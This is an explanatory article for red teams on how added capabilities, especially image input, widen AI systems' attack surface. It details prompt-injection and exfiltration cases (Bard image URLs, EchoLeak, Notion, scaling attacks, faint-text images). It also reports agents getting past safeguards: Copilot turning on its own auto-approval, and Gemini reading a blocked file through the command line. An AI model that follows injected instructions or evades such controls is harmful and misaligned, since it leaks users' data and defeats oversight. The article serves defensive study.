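# How added capabilities such as image input change the attack surface of AI systems

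## What an attack surface is and how a model reads an image

The attack surface of an AI system is every point where an attacker can put something into the system or get something out of it. It usually grows when the system gains a capability, meaning anything it can take in, do, remember or send out. Examples include reading images, browsing the web, calling other programs and keeping notes between conversations. Before adding a capability, a company may ask its red team, a group that attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, what the addition would expose.

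On 13 July 2023, Google let users of its chatbot Bard, later renamed Gemini, include images in their prompts. The feature drew on Google Lens, the company's image-recognition service (Krawczyk and Subramanya, 2023, *Bard's latest update*). The security researcher Johann Rehberger wanted to know whether the ability to analyse images would let whoever made an image steer the chatbot. One day after the launch, he posted a proof of concept (Rehberger, 2023, *Image to Prompt Injection with Google Bard*). He uploaded a picture with instructions written in it and asked Bard to describe the picture. Bard followed the instructions, which set up a harmless internet prank. The test showed that an image could be used to steer Bard, but one picture on one early system doesn't show how often the attack would succeed.

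### Counting the openings

The term "attack surface" comes from software security. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it as all the places on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, influence what happens inside or take data out, so it includes outputs as well as inputs.

The idea became a measurement at Microsoft, where engineers wanted to know whether a new release of Windows was more secure than the last. Howard, Pincus and Wing, in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, proposed counting attack opportunities, which are features more likely than others to serve an attacker, such as open network connections, services that run by default, guest accounts and enabled scripting engines. They chose this over counting bugs or published security bulletins because a bug count misses every bug that nobody has found and treats trivial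 and severe ones alike, while a bulletin count ignores how each machine is set up. They arranged attack opportunities along three dimensions: the resources an attacker wants to control or can use along the way, the channels that lead to those resources, and the access rights that limit what anyone can do with them.

Howard's calculation for Windows adds up weighted instances of 20 such features. Each open network socket adds 1.0. Each background service adds 0.4, plus 0.8 if it runs by default and 0.9 if it runs with administrator rights. Enabling a single feature, Microsoft's web server, raised the score of Windows NT 4.0 dramatically but that of Windows Server 2003 only marginally, so the increase depended heavily on the design of the system. Configuration also mattered, since applying a hardening checklist to NT 4.0 with the web server enabled lowered its score from 598.3 to 395.4.

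Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *An Attack Surface Metric*, put the measure on a more general footing. They look for entry points, the methods through which data comes into a system from outside, and exit points, the methods through which data leaves. To these they add the channels that connect the system to its surroundings and the untrusted data items, such as files, that outsiders and the system both touch. Each item counts in proportion to the damage an attacker could do with it, divided by the effort of gaining the access needed to use it. The result is three sums, one each for methods *m*, channels *c* and data items *i*, where *d* stands for damage potential and *e* for effort:

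$$\left\langle \sum_{m} \frac{d(m)}{e(m)},\ \ \sum_{c} \frac{d(c)}{e(c)},\ \ \sum_{i} \frac{d(i)}{e(i)} \right\rangle$$

A method adds more to a system's attack surface if it runs with full system privileges or if anyone can reach it without logging in.

Neither measure gives the probability of an attack. Howard and colleagues see not having to assign probabilities as an advantage, although they do treat a larger count as a sign that a successful attack is more likely. That inference requires all else to be equal, with both systems facing the same attackers in the same environment. The count doesn't measure how many people want to get in, or whether a given opening has an exploitable flaw behind it. Howard and colleagues also warn against relying on the total, since two systems with quite different weaknesses can have the same total, and they recommend comparing one class of feature at a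 time.

Their formula has another gap, which they acknowledge. It adds up its parts independently, so a socket opened by a service with administrator rights scores the same as one opened by an ordinary service. This matters a good deal for AI because the danger of a hostile image depends mostly on what else the model can do. An attacker can do far less with a model that can only reply in a chat window than with one that can also send mail.

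Recent work applies the count to AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as mail or payment functions. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) defines an agent's attack surface at each step as the number of visible tools that carry medium or high risk. A second version weights each tool by a risk penalty, because the plain count treats a funds transfer and a change to a calendar event as equally severe. This approach works well for comparing sets of tools, but image input is not a tool. If an assistant starts reading strangers' pictures and its tools stay the same, its attack surface does not change under either formula. *MATRA* (2026), a method for modelling threats to agents, covers attack paths as well as components. It reports the risk of the easiest path separately from the exposure across all feasible paths.

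### From picture to tokens

A language model represents each token, or piece of text, as a vector, which is a long list of numbers. A vision-language model takes both images and text as input and responds with text or tool calls. It converts each image into vectors that its language part can process alongside the text vectors.

Software first resizes the picture. Anthropic's *Vision*, the current documentation for its Claude models, lists limits of 2,576 pixels on the long edge and 4,784 visual tokens for Claude 4.7 and later. A screenshot of 3840 × 2160 pixels shrinks to 2576 × 1449 on those models and to 1456 × 819 on the others. The token limit can also shrink a picture that is within the edge limit. In Anthropic's example, a scanned A4 page of 1075 × 1520 pixels meets the other models' edge limit but still shrinks to 924 × 1307, after which the software pads it to a multiple of 28 pixels.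 With OpenAI's models, the application can also choose the level of detail. OpenAI's developer guide lists a low-detail setting for GPT-6 Astra, its current flagship, that fits every picture within 512 × 512 pixels, while the default keeps all but enormous images at their original size. The picture that reaches the model may therefore differ from the file that a user looked at or a filter scanned, and some attacks exploit that difference.

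The model next divides the image into patches, which are small squares of pixels. Many models then combine neighbouring patches, so one visual token represents a larger square. The table's figures for open models come from *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) and *VTCBench* (2025), a benchmark for models that read long texts as images. The figures for Claude and GPT-6 Astra follow from the companies' rules for sizing and billing, which may not match how the models work internally.

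| Model | Patches, in pixels | Area behind one token | Tokens for an 896 × 896 image | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (Google) | 14 × 14, pooled 4 × 4 | 56 × 56 | 256 | *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* |
| Qwen2.5-VL (Alibaba) | 14 × 14, merged 2 × 2 | 28 × 28 | 1,024 | *VTCBench* |
| Qwen3-VL (Alibaba) | 16 × 16, merged 2 × 2 | 32 × 32 | 784 | *VTCBench* |
| Claude | 28 × 28 | 28 × 28 | 1,024 | Anthropic |
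| GPT-6 Astra, default detail | 32 × 32 | 32 × 32 | 784, before a billing factor of 1.2 | OpenAI |

Gemma 3 uses a single token to represent each square of 56 by 56 pixels, which may contain several letters of small print. Text that a person can read in the original image may therefore be lost.

The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes how an open model encodes an image. A vision encoder, a neural network of 300 to 400 million parameters, turns the patches into vectors of visual features. A smaller network, the merger, compresses each block of two by two features into one visual token with the same length as the vectors that stand for words. The developers first trained the merger alone, with the rest of the model frozen, on about 67 billion tokens of captioned images, visual knowledge and text recognition. They then trained all the parts together. Reading was a major aim of the training,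 and the data included 30 million samples for text recognition, about 30 million synthetic ones in 29 more languages, and millions of PDF documents. A model uses the same skill to read a contract in a photograph and to read an attacker's sentence in one, so a developer cannot remove the second use and keep the first.

Finally, the model combines the visual tokens with the text. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) describes the usual arrangement for Qwen3.5, a later model of the same family, in which the visual tokens are inserted among the language tokens and one network processes both together. In the model of the *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026), visual tokens never enter the text sequence. Twelve of the model's 48 layers use information from them, and the other 36 work on text alone. Bard in 2023 may have used a third method, since Google Lens analysed the photo and could have passed its findings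 to Bard as plain text. In each case, the words in a picture end up influencing the same network that interprets the user's request.

### Why the sequence does not separate data from instructions

The model has some means of distinguishing images from typed text. The software around it, called the harness, marks where each speaker's turn begins and where an image appears. In Qwen3.5, each visual token also carries coordinates for its place in the picture. This information identifies where a token came from, but it doesn't determine whether the model should obey what the token conveys.

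A programmer can send a database a command and a customer's entry separately, and the database will then never execute the entry, whatever it contains. A language model has no separate channel for data. The markers that divide its input are processed by the same learned computation as the rest of the input, and how reliably the model follows them depends on its training. More training can make a model less likely to follow text in an image, but it doesn't rule this out.

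The markers can also misidentify where content came from. In Anthropic's standard example, a single message labeled as the user's contains both a picture and the typed request "Describe this image." If the user saved the picture from a website, a stranger's words in it are labeled as the user's. Screenshots that a tool returns are in a separate block, which at least records their origin. Claude also has access to every image from earlier turns of a conversation, so an instruction in an image that it ignored in the first exchange is still present in the tenth.

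A blanket rule against following instructions in images would not work, because users sometimes want the model to follow them. For example, people photograph a handwritten exercise and ask for the solution, or upload a form and ask the model to fill it in according to its instructions.

Howard and colleagues described an older attack pattern that fits image input fairly closely. A worm arrives as an executable program inside a carrier, such as an email, which the receiving machine treats as data. Some program then extracts the payload, and an interpreter runs it. With image input, the picture is the carrier, the writing in it is the payload and the language model is the interpreter. *MATRA* draws the same parallel for prompt injection in general, comparing it with code injection, and adds that agents blur the boundary between instructions and data. The classic remedy was to remove the interpreter,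 for instance by turning off macros in documents, but here the interpreter is the product itself.

In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed that an older model, GPT-4-turbo, could mistake text in an image for its task. They wrote 12 differently worded instructions in bright, plainly visible text on ordinary photographs. Depending on the wording, 73% to 100% of attempts made the model produce the attackers' output instead of a description. When the text had to blend into the picture, the best configuration succeeded in 64% of attempts. Each query contained only the picture, so the model had no competing instruction from a user. The results therefore do not measure how often text in an image would override a user's explicit request, or how models from 2026 would respond.

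Rehberger also wondered whether an attack could come through an image file's metadata, such as captions and camera details. Anthropic states that Claude does not receive image metadata, and OpenAI states that its models do not process metadata or original file names. An application built on these models can still expose them to such an attack if it extracts a caption or file name and adds it to the prompt.

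### Who attacks whom

The same picture can serve three different attacks. They differ in who supplies the picture and whose wishes it overrides.

In a jailbreak, the user tries to get around restrictions that the developer trained into the model. For example, if the model refuses a typed request, the user might upload an image containing the same request, hoping that the refusal training covered images less thoroughly than text.

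Prompt injection is content that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or its operator, the business that deploys it. The injection is direct when the attacker is the user. For example, an online shop might run an assistant that assesses photos of damaged goods. A customer could photograph a broken vase next to a card with an instruction, worded like shop policy, to issue a full refund. This attack does not involve the developer's rules on dangerous content, but if the model complies, the shop loses the money.

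In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else. For example, a user asks an assistant to sort their email, and a picture attached to one message contains an instruction to forward the other messages. The user may never have opened the attachment. Rehberger's test showed how this attack works but had no victim, because he both made the picture and uploaded it.

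Papers define jailbreaks and prompt injection differently. *SoK* (2026), an overview of attacks on AI agents, gives jailbreaks as an example of direct prompt injection. Nagaraja and colleagues separate direct from indirect injection by whether the text is in the prompt itself or in outside content that the model processes. For a red team, it is more helpful to ask who is attacking whom, because the location of an image can mislead. If a user finds a hostile picture online and uploads it in good faith, the picture is in the user's own prompt, but a stranger made it and the user is the target. The available responses also depend on who the attacker is. A company can suspend the account of a customer who jailbreaks its model, but it can't do that to a stranger who put a hostile picture on a web page and has no account.

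### Reading images and displaying them

Product announcements tend to group displaying images with reading them, though the two create different security risks. Google's *What's ahead for Bard*, a preview of the 2023 features, describes both pictures in Bard's answers and pictures in users' prompts. An image that the model reads is an input, and it becomes an untrusted source as soon as someone other than the user or operator can determine what it contains. When the application displays an image as output, it usually fetches the file from a web address, and if an attacker can influence that address, the request can carry text from the conversation to the attacker's server.

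That second risk doesn't depend on whether the model can read images. A text-only model can still write an image's address into its answer, and a chat window that loads such images will then contact the server. Conversely, an assistant in a plain-text terminal may read every screenshot it receives and display none. A product team that asks for "image support" may therefore be asking for a new route into the system, a new route out of it, or both. Reading and displaying images are not entirely separate, though, because Anthropic and OpenAI both accept a web address in place of an image file, so reading an image can begin with a request to someone else's server.

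## Describing what a requested capability adds

A capability request is a proposal to add or widen a capability. It usually describes what users will gain, such as being able to photograph a receipt or having the assistant remember their preferences, but the red team needs to know what an attacker would gain. It can find out by comparing an inventory of the current system with one of the system as it would be after the change.

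### The inventory

The inventory has four parts. Untrusted sources include incoming mail and web pages. Private data is anything the model can read that an outsider should not see, including the current conversation. Exits are actions and outputs through which an attack takes effect, such as sending mail, writing a file or loading a link. Persistent state is whatever remains after a session ends, such as saved notes, files and settings.

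OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses a similar pairing of entry and exit. An attacker needs a source, meaning a way to influence the system, and a sink, meaning a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin give examples of both for AI agents. Sources include emails, web pages, proposed code changes, third-party packages and out-of-date files, while sinks include the command line, files, the network and cloud services. Out-of-date files are on the list because accidents, as well as attackers, can mislead an agent.

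Some things belong in several parts of the inventory. A mailbox is an untrusted source because anyone can send mail to it, and private data because it holds old correspondence. If the assistant can send mail, the mailbox is also a way for data to leave the system.

It is prudent to assume that any source can lead to any exit. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), who work with Microsoft's AI Red Team, advise assuming that a language model given untrusted input can produce any output, and that one given private data may reveal it. They also recommend starting from the possible harm and working back to the attacks that could cause it. The same model poses far more risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps with creative writing, so the inventory should name the data concerned, for example "payroll files" rather than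 "internal documents".

The red team must also check the inventory against the running system, because the two can differ. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes test machines that had live internet access because of a misconfiguration. The company had told its models that there was no access, and neither it nor its testing partner knew that there was.

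### Counting attack paths

Suppose a company's mail assistant reads the text of incoming messages and shared documents, and can send mail and edit those documents. It has two untrusted sources and two exits, which makes four attack paths, each running from one source through the model to one exit. The product team now asks for image input so that the assistant can read pictures attached to messages. The same release might also let the chat window display pictures from the web.

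| | Today | With image input | With image input and display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted sources | Message text, shared documents | Message text, shared documents, attached pictures | Message text, shared documents, attached pictures |
| Private data | Text of messages and documents | The same, plus whatever the pictures show | The same, plus whatever the pictures show |
| Exits | Sending mail, editing documents | Sending mail, editing documents | Sending mail, editing documents, loading pictures from web addresses |
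| What persists | Sent mail, edited documents | Sent mail, edited documents | Sent mail, edited documents |
| Attack paths | 2 × 2 = 4 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 3 × 3 = 9 |

The private-data row is easy to overlook. Adding image input to a text-only assistant lets it reveal what is on any passport scans that employees have received.

With *s* sources and *e* exits, there are *s* × *e* paths. A new source adds *e* paths and a new exit adds *s*. Adding one of each creates more than the sum of the two, because the new source can also lead to the new exit:

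$$(s+1)(e+1) - se = s + e + 1$$

For the mail assistant, that makes five new paths. One runs from attached pictures to displayed pictures, both of which are new. The other four connect something new to something the company had already approved, such as an attached picture to the sending of mail. If the red team tested the new features only with each other, it would miss those four. The five paths can therefore serve as a list of tests, each checking whether content from the path's source can bring about its action.

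The number of paths does not measure risk, for some of the same reasons that counting features in Windows did not. The total depends on how finely the team divides the sources and exits. Someone who treats a message's subject line and body as separate sources will count more paths for the same assistant. Paths also differ in the harm their exits allow and in how readily the model follows instructions from their sources.

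*Erase the Injected Region* (Hong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives figures on how much sources can differ. In the benchmark it uses, the model receives an image, recording or video containing a planted instruction, along with a question about the file that is unrelated to the instruction. The instruction is a block of black text on white at one side of an image, synthetic speech in a recording, or an inserted clip of white text on black in a video. The attacker's goal was to make the model output a random string. With no defence, a small open model, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, fully carried out the planted instruction in 4.6% of image tests, 8.5% of audio tests and 26.9% of video tests. Each type of input would add the same number of paths to an inventory, despite these different rates. The researchers did not revise the attacks in response to the model's behaviour, so a determined attacker might do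 better.

In the same experiment, the model answered 60.6% of users' questions correctly on clean recordings but only 25.9% on recordings with a planted instruction. It followed the planted instruction, fully or in part, in 18.4% of cases. An attacker who only wants to spoil the assistant's work can therefore succeed more often than the attack success rate suggests.

Whether image input is more dangerous than text input depends on the attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an operation in which Microsoft's testers tried to jailbreak a vision-language model. The model usually refused typed requests for illegal content but often complied when the testers wrote the instructions on a picture. The operation predates 2025, and their report doesn't name the model.

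For prompt injection, *Render Before Reading* (2026) provides evidence of the opposite effect. Its defence converts untrusted text into an image before the model reads it, which substantially lowered attack success in tests on ten vision-language models. The paper suggests this is because models in training mostly encounter images as things to describe, and seldom as commands to obey. The two findings can both be true, since refusing a user's harmful request and ignoring instructions in untrusted content are different skills. The mail assistant's red team therefore can't assume that attached pictures are either riskier or safer than message text.

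### The lethal trifecta

How much an attacker can gain from a path depends largely on what the model can read. Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", turned this into a widely used rule of thumb in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, which warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, collect private data and send it out. Willison counts images as untrusted content, and loading an image or offering the user a link to click as external communication. He lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found such a flaw since April 2023. The vendors fixed almost all of the flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave.

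When someone requests a new capability, the red team can ask which of the three conditions the product already meets and whether the capability would add a missing one. A capability that looks harmless by itself can still add the last missing condition.

In 2023, Google introduced Extensions, which let Bard read a user's Gmail, Drive and Docs, among other services. *Hacking Google Bard*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes how anyone could share a Google document with a user without the user's consent, and Bard might later read it. Extensions therefore exposed Bard to untrusted content as well as giving it access to new private data.

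Data could leave through Bard's existing ability to display images, since an image's address can carry text from the conversation. Google guarded against this with a content security policy, which tells the browser which domains a page may load content from. But the policy allowed Google's own domains, and Google lets anyone run small scripts on one of them. Rehberger used such a script to record incoming requests. In his demonstration, a hostile document made Bard put part of the user's chat history into an image address, which the browser then sent to his script. He reported the flaw on 19 September 2023, and Google confirmed a month later that it had been fixed.

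A review of Extensions alone would have found no new way for data to leave the system. In *Hacking Google Bard*, a comment on the case, Willison called such attacks inevitable wherever a system combines private data with untrusted input. His later formulation added a third condition, a way to send data out. This makes it more useful for an inventory, because that condition is often the easiest for a product team to change.

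EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let data out by a route that was harder to spot. Copilot answers employees' questions using their mail and their company's files. Researchers at the security firm Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it in May, and both made it public in June. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack in *EchoLeak*. An outsider sends an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asks Copilot about something at work, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal material. It follows the instructions and puts sensitive details into the address of an image in its answer. The program that displays the answer loads the image, which sends the details out without the employee clicking anything.

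The attack got past three safeguards. Microsoft's classifier for detecting injected instructions missed the email, which read like an ordinary business request to a human colleague. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed one way of writing them. The content security policy blocked unknown domains but allowed a Microsoft Teams service that fetches web addresses on request, and this service passed the data on.

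Copilot could not send mail by itself, so a list of its tools would not have included this exit. The exit consisted of the part of the harness that displayed the model's answer and a trusted service that would contact any server. An inventory of exits therefore has to cover what the surrounding software does with the model's output and which permitted services will forward a request.

Rehberger extracted chat history from Bard almost two years before EchoLeak, so it is hard to accept Reddy and Gujral's claim that EchoLeak was the first known case in which prompt injection led to concrete data theft from a production system. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, regards EchoLeak as an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw,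 so EchoLeak, like the Bard case, is a researcher's demonstration.

The trifecta covers only data theft. An attacker who wants an undeserved refund or a deleted file needs only an untrusted source that the system reads and a harmful action it can take. The inventory therefore also includes actions that send no data out, and anything that persists.

Sources disagree about how easily attackers can exploit the combination in the newest products. OpenAI reports that most known attempts to extract secrets from ChatGPT fail because it trained the model to refuse, though it gives no rates. Willison (2026), whose blog collects cases of the trifecta, discusses a test of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which Anthropic commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs. The testers made 720 attempts across 72 scenarios of indirect prompt injection, and none succeeded against three current Claude models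 in the agent's auto mode, which automatically blocks actions it judges harmful. Willison would like more independent confirmation, and he doubts that any such mode could stop an attack in which ordinary-looking instructions lead the agent to install a malicious package. The result is strong evidence about those 72 scenarios in that product, but it isn't a reason to drop the paths from the inventory of another product with a different harness.

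### What different additions bring

Different capabilities change different parts of the inventory. In the table below, "reach" means the data and systems that the model, or an attacker steering it, can access.

| Addition | Untrusted source | Exit | Persistence | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image, audio or video input | Yes | Only if the application fetches or displays files | Within the conversation | Contents of the user's own media |
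| Browsing and retrieval | Yes | Yes, if requests can carry data | Usually none | Web pages or stored documents |
| Tools | If they return outsiders' content | If they send or change something | If they write files or settings | Whatever their permissions allow |
| Memory | Once it contains an attacker's text | Saving a note | Yes | Earlier conversations |
| Network access | If it brings content in | Yes | Usually none | Every server the system can contact |

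**Images.** A picture can carry instructions that its user does not notice. In *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models*, Ding, Xia and colleagues (2026) combined a faint text overlay with slight changes to the pixels. They report better results than earlier methods against several closed commercial models. *Walking the Embedding Space* (2026) describes an attack that uses an image to extract documents from a retrieval system, which looks up stored material and passes it to the model. According to the paper, the filters that companies use against prompt injection work on text and do not examine the pixels of an accompanying image. It therefore helps to record beside each source in the inventory which filters inspect it. If the mail assistant's filter checks only message text, image input adds a source that no filter inspects.

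A model that accepts audio can be attacked through recordings, which often come from people other than the user. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who can alter a recording but cannot see or change what the user asks about it. Small changes to the sound, disguised as the natural echo of a room, caused the model to act on the attacker's instructions. Across 13 models, average success rates ranged from 79% to 96% with user requests the attack had not been prepared for. The same method made commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft Azure run sensitive searches, download files from the attacker and email out user information.

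The attacker needs the weights of the target model or a closely related one, so the finding is most relevant to products built on openly released models. The study also shows that many people can supply input to a single audio feature. For example, every participant in an online meeting contributes to the recording that an assistant later summarises.

**Video.** An attacker can use a video file to attack a system before the model processes it. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a video application that used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common program for processing media files. An attacker could upload a crafted file that made the company's server send requests to its own internal systems. The operators updated the program and cut it off from the network. This was an ordinary software flaw from before 2025, and safety training for the model would not have prevented it. Any new file format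 requires software to open it, and that software belongs in the inventory too.

**Browsing and retrieval.** A lookup sends a request out as well as bringing information in. In September 2025, a researcher showed how an attacker could exploit this in the agent in Notion, a workspace application. As Willison recounts, a PDF with white text on a white background instructed the agent to collect a list of clients and their revenue. The agent then passed the data to its web search function as part of a web address. Because the function accepted addresses as well as search terms, the attacker's server received the data. The inventory lists this function as both a source and an exit, though a product team might have described it as read-only.

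**Tools.** A single tool can meet all three conditions of the trifecta. Willison gives the example of GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside services. An agent using the server could read public bug reports that anyone can file, open private code repositories and publish proposed changes. In their review of published attacks, *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) add that the access token covered every repository the user had authorised and that the server did not ask for confirmation before reading a file. The token therefore determined what the tool could reach, which could be far more than the task required.

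An exit for data can also look internal. In May 2026, Willison reported a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval. The messages could contain images from outside servers, and opening a message made the mail program request them. An attacker could use those requests to obtain download links for the user's files. An inventory that listed "sends mail to the user only" would have left out this route to outside servers.

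**Memory.** Stored memories give an attacker more to steal. In July 2026, the researcher Ayush Paul published an attack on Anthropic's Claude chatbot, which remembered details from past conversations and could open web pages. To prevent attackers from having Claude write private data into a web address, Anthropic let it open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned. According to Willison, Claude could also follow links on pages it had already opened. A hostile site could use this exception to offer a series of links and have Claude spell out what it remembered by choosing among them. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since removed the exception.

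Memory can also preserve an attack. Saving a note is an exit because it makes a lasting change, and if an attacker influenced the note's content, it is an untrusted source when the assistant later reads it. Adding memory to the mail assistant would therefore increase its paths from four to nine, and some of them would begin in one session and end in another.

Maloyan and Namiot describe a related case from 2025 in which a changed setting persisted. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant separate from Microsoft 365 Copilot, could write to its own settings file. An instruction planted in a code comment or bug report could make it turn on automatic approval, after which it ran its tools without asking the user. This made every later attack easier. Microsoft fixed this in August 2025 by requiring the user to turn the setting on. An inventory should therefore mark any file that controls the system's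 own safeguards, because a seemingly harmless ability to edit files may let the system switch those safeguards off.

**Network access.** Companies often limit an agent's network access to a list of approved domains. This helps only if attackers cannot receive data at any of them. In January 2026, the security firm PromptArmor examined Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. Cowork's approved list included Anthropic's own service for developers, where any customer can store files. As Willison explains, an attacker could have the agent upload the user's files to the attacker's own account. Google's coding tool Antigravity had a similar weakness in November 2025, since its default list included a public site where anyone could collect web requests sent to them. The inventory should therefore record who can receive data at each approved domain.

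### When the request is a better model

A company can also change its attack surface by replacing only the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues call a model "capability constrained" when it lacks an ability that an attack depends on. Their example is an instruction written in base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A large model may decode the instruction and follow it, while a small one may be unable to decode it. Testing the small model for this attack would probably waste time, but the test becomes necessary once the company switches to the large one.

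Such an upgrade doesn't change the number of sources and exits, so the path count stays the same. The red team should still treat the upgrade as a capability request, because attacks that used to fail because the system wasn't capable enough may now work.

Image resolution is a likely example. Claude 4.7 and later receive large screenshots in finer detail than older Claude models do, so they may be able to read small print that the older models could not, whether it comes from a user's spreadsheet or from an attacker.

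A more capable model can also gain access to more data. By default, Antigravity refused to open files that a project had marked for exclusion from its shared code. In PromptArmor's demonstration, which Willison describes, Gemini tried to open a file of passwords and keys, was refused, and then worked out that it could read the file through the command line instead. A less capable model might have stopped at the refusal, and the restriction would have appeared to work.

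Attackers exploit a model's ability to follow instructions. When Microsoft tested its Phi-3 models, the larger ones were generally better at following users' instructions, and Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that this may also make models easier to jailbreak. OpenAI, however, reports that simple prompt injections have become less effective as models have become smarter. Attackers have responded with messages that resemble the deception used against people. One example from 2025 posed as a routine email about a company restructuring and worked in half of OpenAI's tests with a particular user request.

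Hong and colleagues repeated their tests on a larger model of the same family, with 7 billion parameters instead of 3 billion. The share of attacks that fully succeeded rose from 4.6% to 8.3% for images, barely changed for audio (8.5% to 8.0%), and fell from 26.9% to 16.3% for video. Both models are small by current standards, so these figures are weak evidence about the leading commercial systems. But they show that an upgrade can make one type of input safer and another more dangerous, so a team cannot rely on its old test results for the new model.

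## How attacks through images work

Visual prompt injection, meaning prompt injection carried by an image, takes five main forms, all of which require the attacker to get an image to the model. Some images exploit the model's ability to read, which tends to improve from one model to the next. Others exploit the exact weights of one model, or the software that resizes an image before the model receives it. How far an old test result applies to a new model therefore depends on what the attack exploits.

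| Type | What else the attacker must know | What a person sees | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable text | That the model reads images | The instruction | Success rates, mostly on older models |
| Faint text | Roughly how faint the text can be before the model misses it | An ordinary picture, unless they look closely | Success rates on an older model, demonstrations on products |
| Text that appears after shrinking | How the software shrinks pictures | A different picture from the one the model receives | Demonstrations on products |
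| Optimised pixel changes | The weights of the target or of a similar model | Slight noise | Success rates, mostly on open models |
| Symbols | That the model can solve picture puzzles | A row of icons | Demonstrations |

### Readable and faint text

In the simplest attack, the attacker puts a written instruction in an image the model will read. The attacker doesn't need access to the model's weights or even a digital file, since a sign or a printed T-shirt works once someone photographs it. *Securing Agentic AI*, a post by NVIDIA's red team, describes a model that wrote a small program because a line of code appeared on a shirt in the picture. People can see the instruction too, so the attack works best when nobody looks at the image, for instance when an assistant sorts a mailbox overnight.

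Attacks that hide text in an image work only if the model can read that text, and early models often could not. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* that such attacks failed on MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, three early open models, because the models did not recognise even plain black words on a white background.

A model that can read text in an image may still ignore an instruction written there. In *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared their own method with visible text. The visible text redirected the model in an average of 1.6% of test images across six open models, and in at most 4.9% on Qwen2.5-VL, the newest. Nagaraja and colleagues had reached 73% to 100% on GPT-4-turbo, but with no user request alongside the planted text.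 In the newer experiment, the user had asked for a short description of the picture and its text. The models and the wording also differed, so the two experiments don't show how much the user's request matters.

A model can also read text that is too faint for most people to notice. Nagaraja and colleagues measured how hiding text this way affects an attack's success rate. When they blended the lettering into the photograph pixel by pixel, the best configuration succeeded in at most 10% of attempts. Matching each letter to its immediate surroundings raised the best result to 25%. Using a single tint for the whole text, slightly lighter than the area behind it, raised it to 41%. Adding a line to the instruction telling the model to ignore the objects in the photo increased this to 64%, but the same expanded instruction succeeded in only 18% of attempts when the tint was not lightened.

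Shrinking the lettering also makes attacks less likely to succeed. With bright lettering at 30% of its original size, 303 of 800 attempts succeeded. At 20%, 80 succeeded, and at 10%, none did. This is probably because several small letters can fall into one visual token.

The researchers describe their best images as inconspicuous to human observers, but they report no test with human viewers. They measured only how much the pixels had changed, so it is unknown how many people would overlook the text.

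*Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, by Chaikin and Sahib, demonstrates the same weakness in Comet, an AI browser made by Perplexity. As the researcher Olejnik explains, an attacker puts barely visible text in an image on a web page. When a user takes a screenshot of the page and asks Comet about it, the software extracts the text, and the assistant treats it as the user's instruction. The page needs no malicious code. Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, which makes a competing browser, so they had a commercial interest in the finding.

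### Text that appears when the picture shrinks

An attacker can also hide an instruction by exploiting the resizing step. The user sees the original file, but the model receives a smaller copy, which some shrinking methods can make look quite different. Attackers had used this technique against older image-recognition systems that required a fixed image size. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits in August 2025, adapted it to prompt injection.

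The simplest method of shrinking, nearest-neighbour scaling, keeps some pixels and discards the others. Suppose the software reduces a picture of 4,000 × 4,000 pixels to 1,000 × 1,000. Each block of 4 × 4 pixels becomes a single pixel, which the software copies from one position in the block. The share of the original pixels that decides what the model sees is

$$\frac{1}{4 \times 4} = 6.25\%$$

When a 16-million-pixel image is shrunk by keeping one pixel from each block of 16, only one million pixels determine the smaller image. An attacker can write a message in those pixels and leave an innocent photograph in the rest. The message looks much fainter to a person viewing the original, because the eye blends neighbouring pixels together. Changing one pixel in a block from black to white raises the block's average brightness by only about 16 steps on a 255-step scale.

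If the software shrinks each side by a factor of *k*, the share of pixels that determine the smaller image is 1/*k*². The further a picture exceeds the model's size limit, the more room the attacker has. Under this method, reducing a 3840 × 2160 screenshot to 1456 × 819, as older Claude models require, would leave 14% of the original pixels determining the result. Reducing it to 2576 × 1449, the size for newer Claude models, would leave 45%. These figures are only calculations for this method, and many programs use others.

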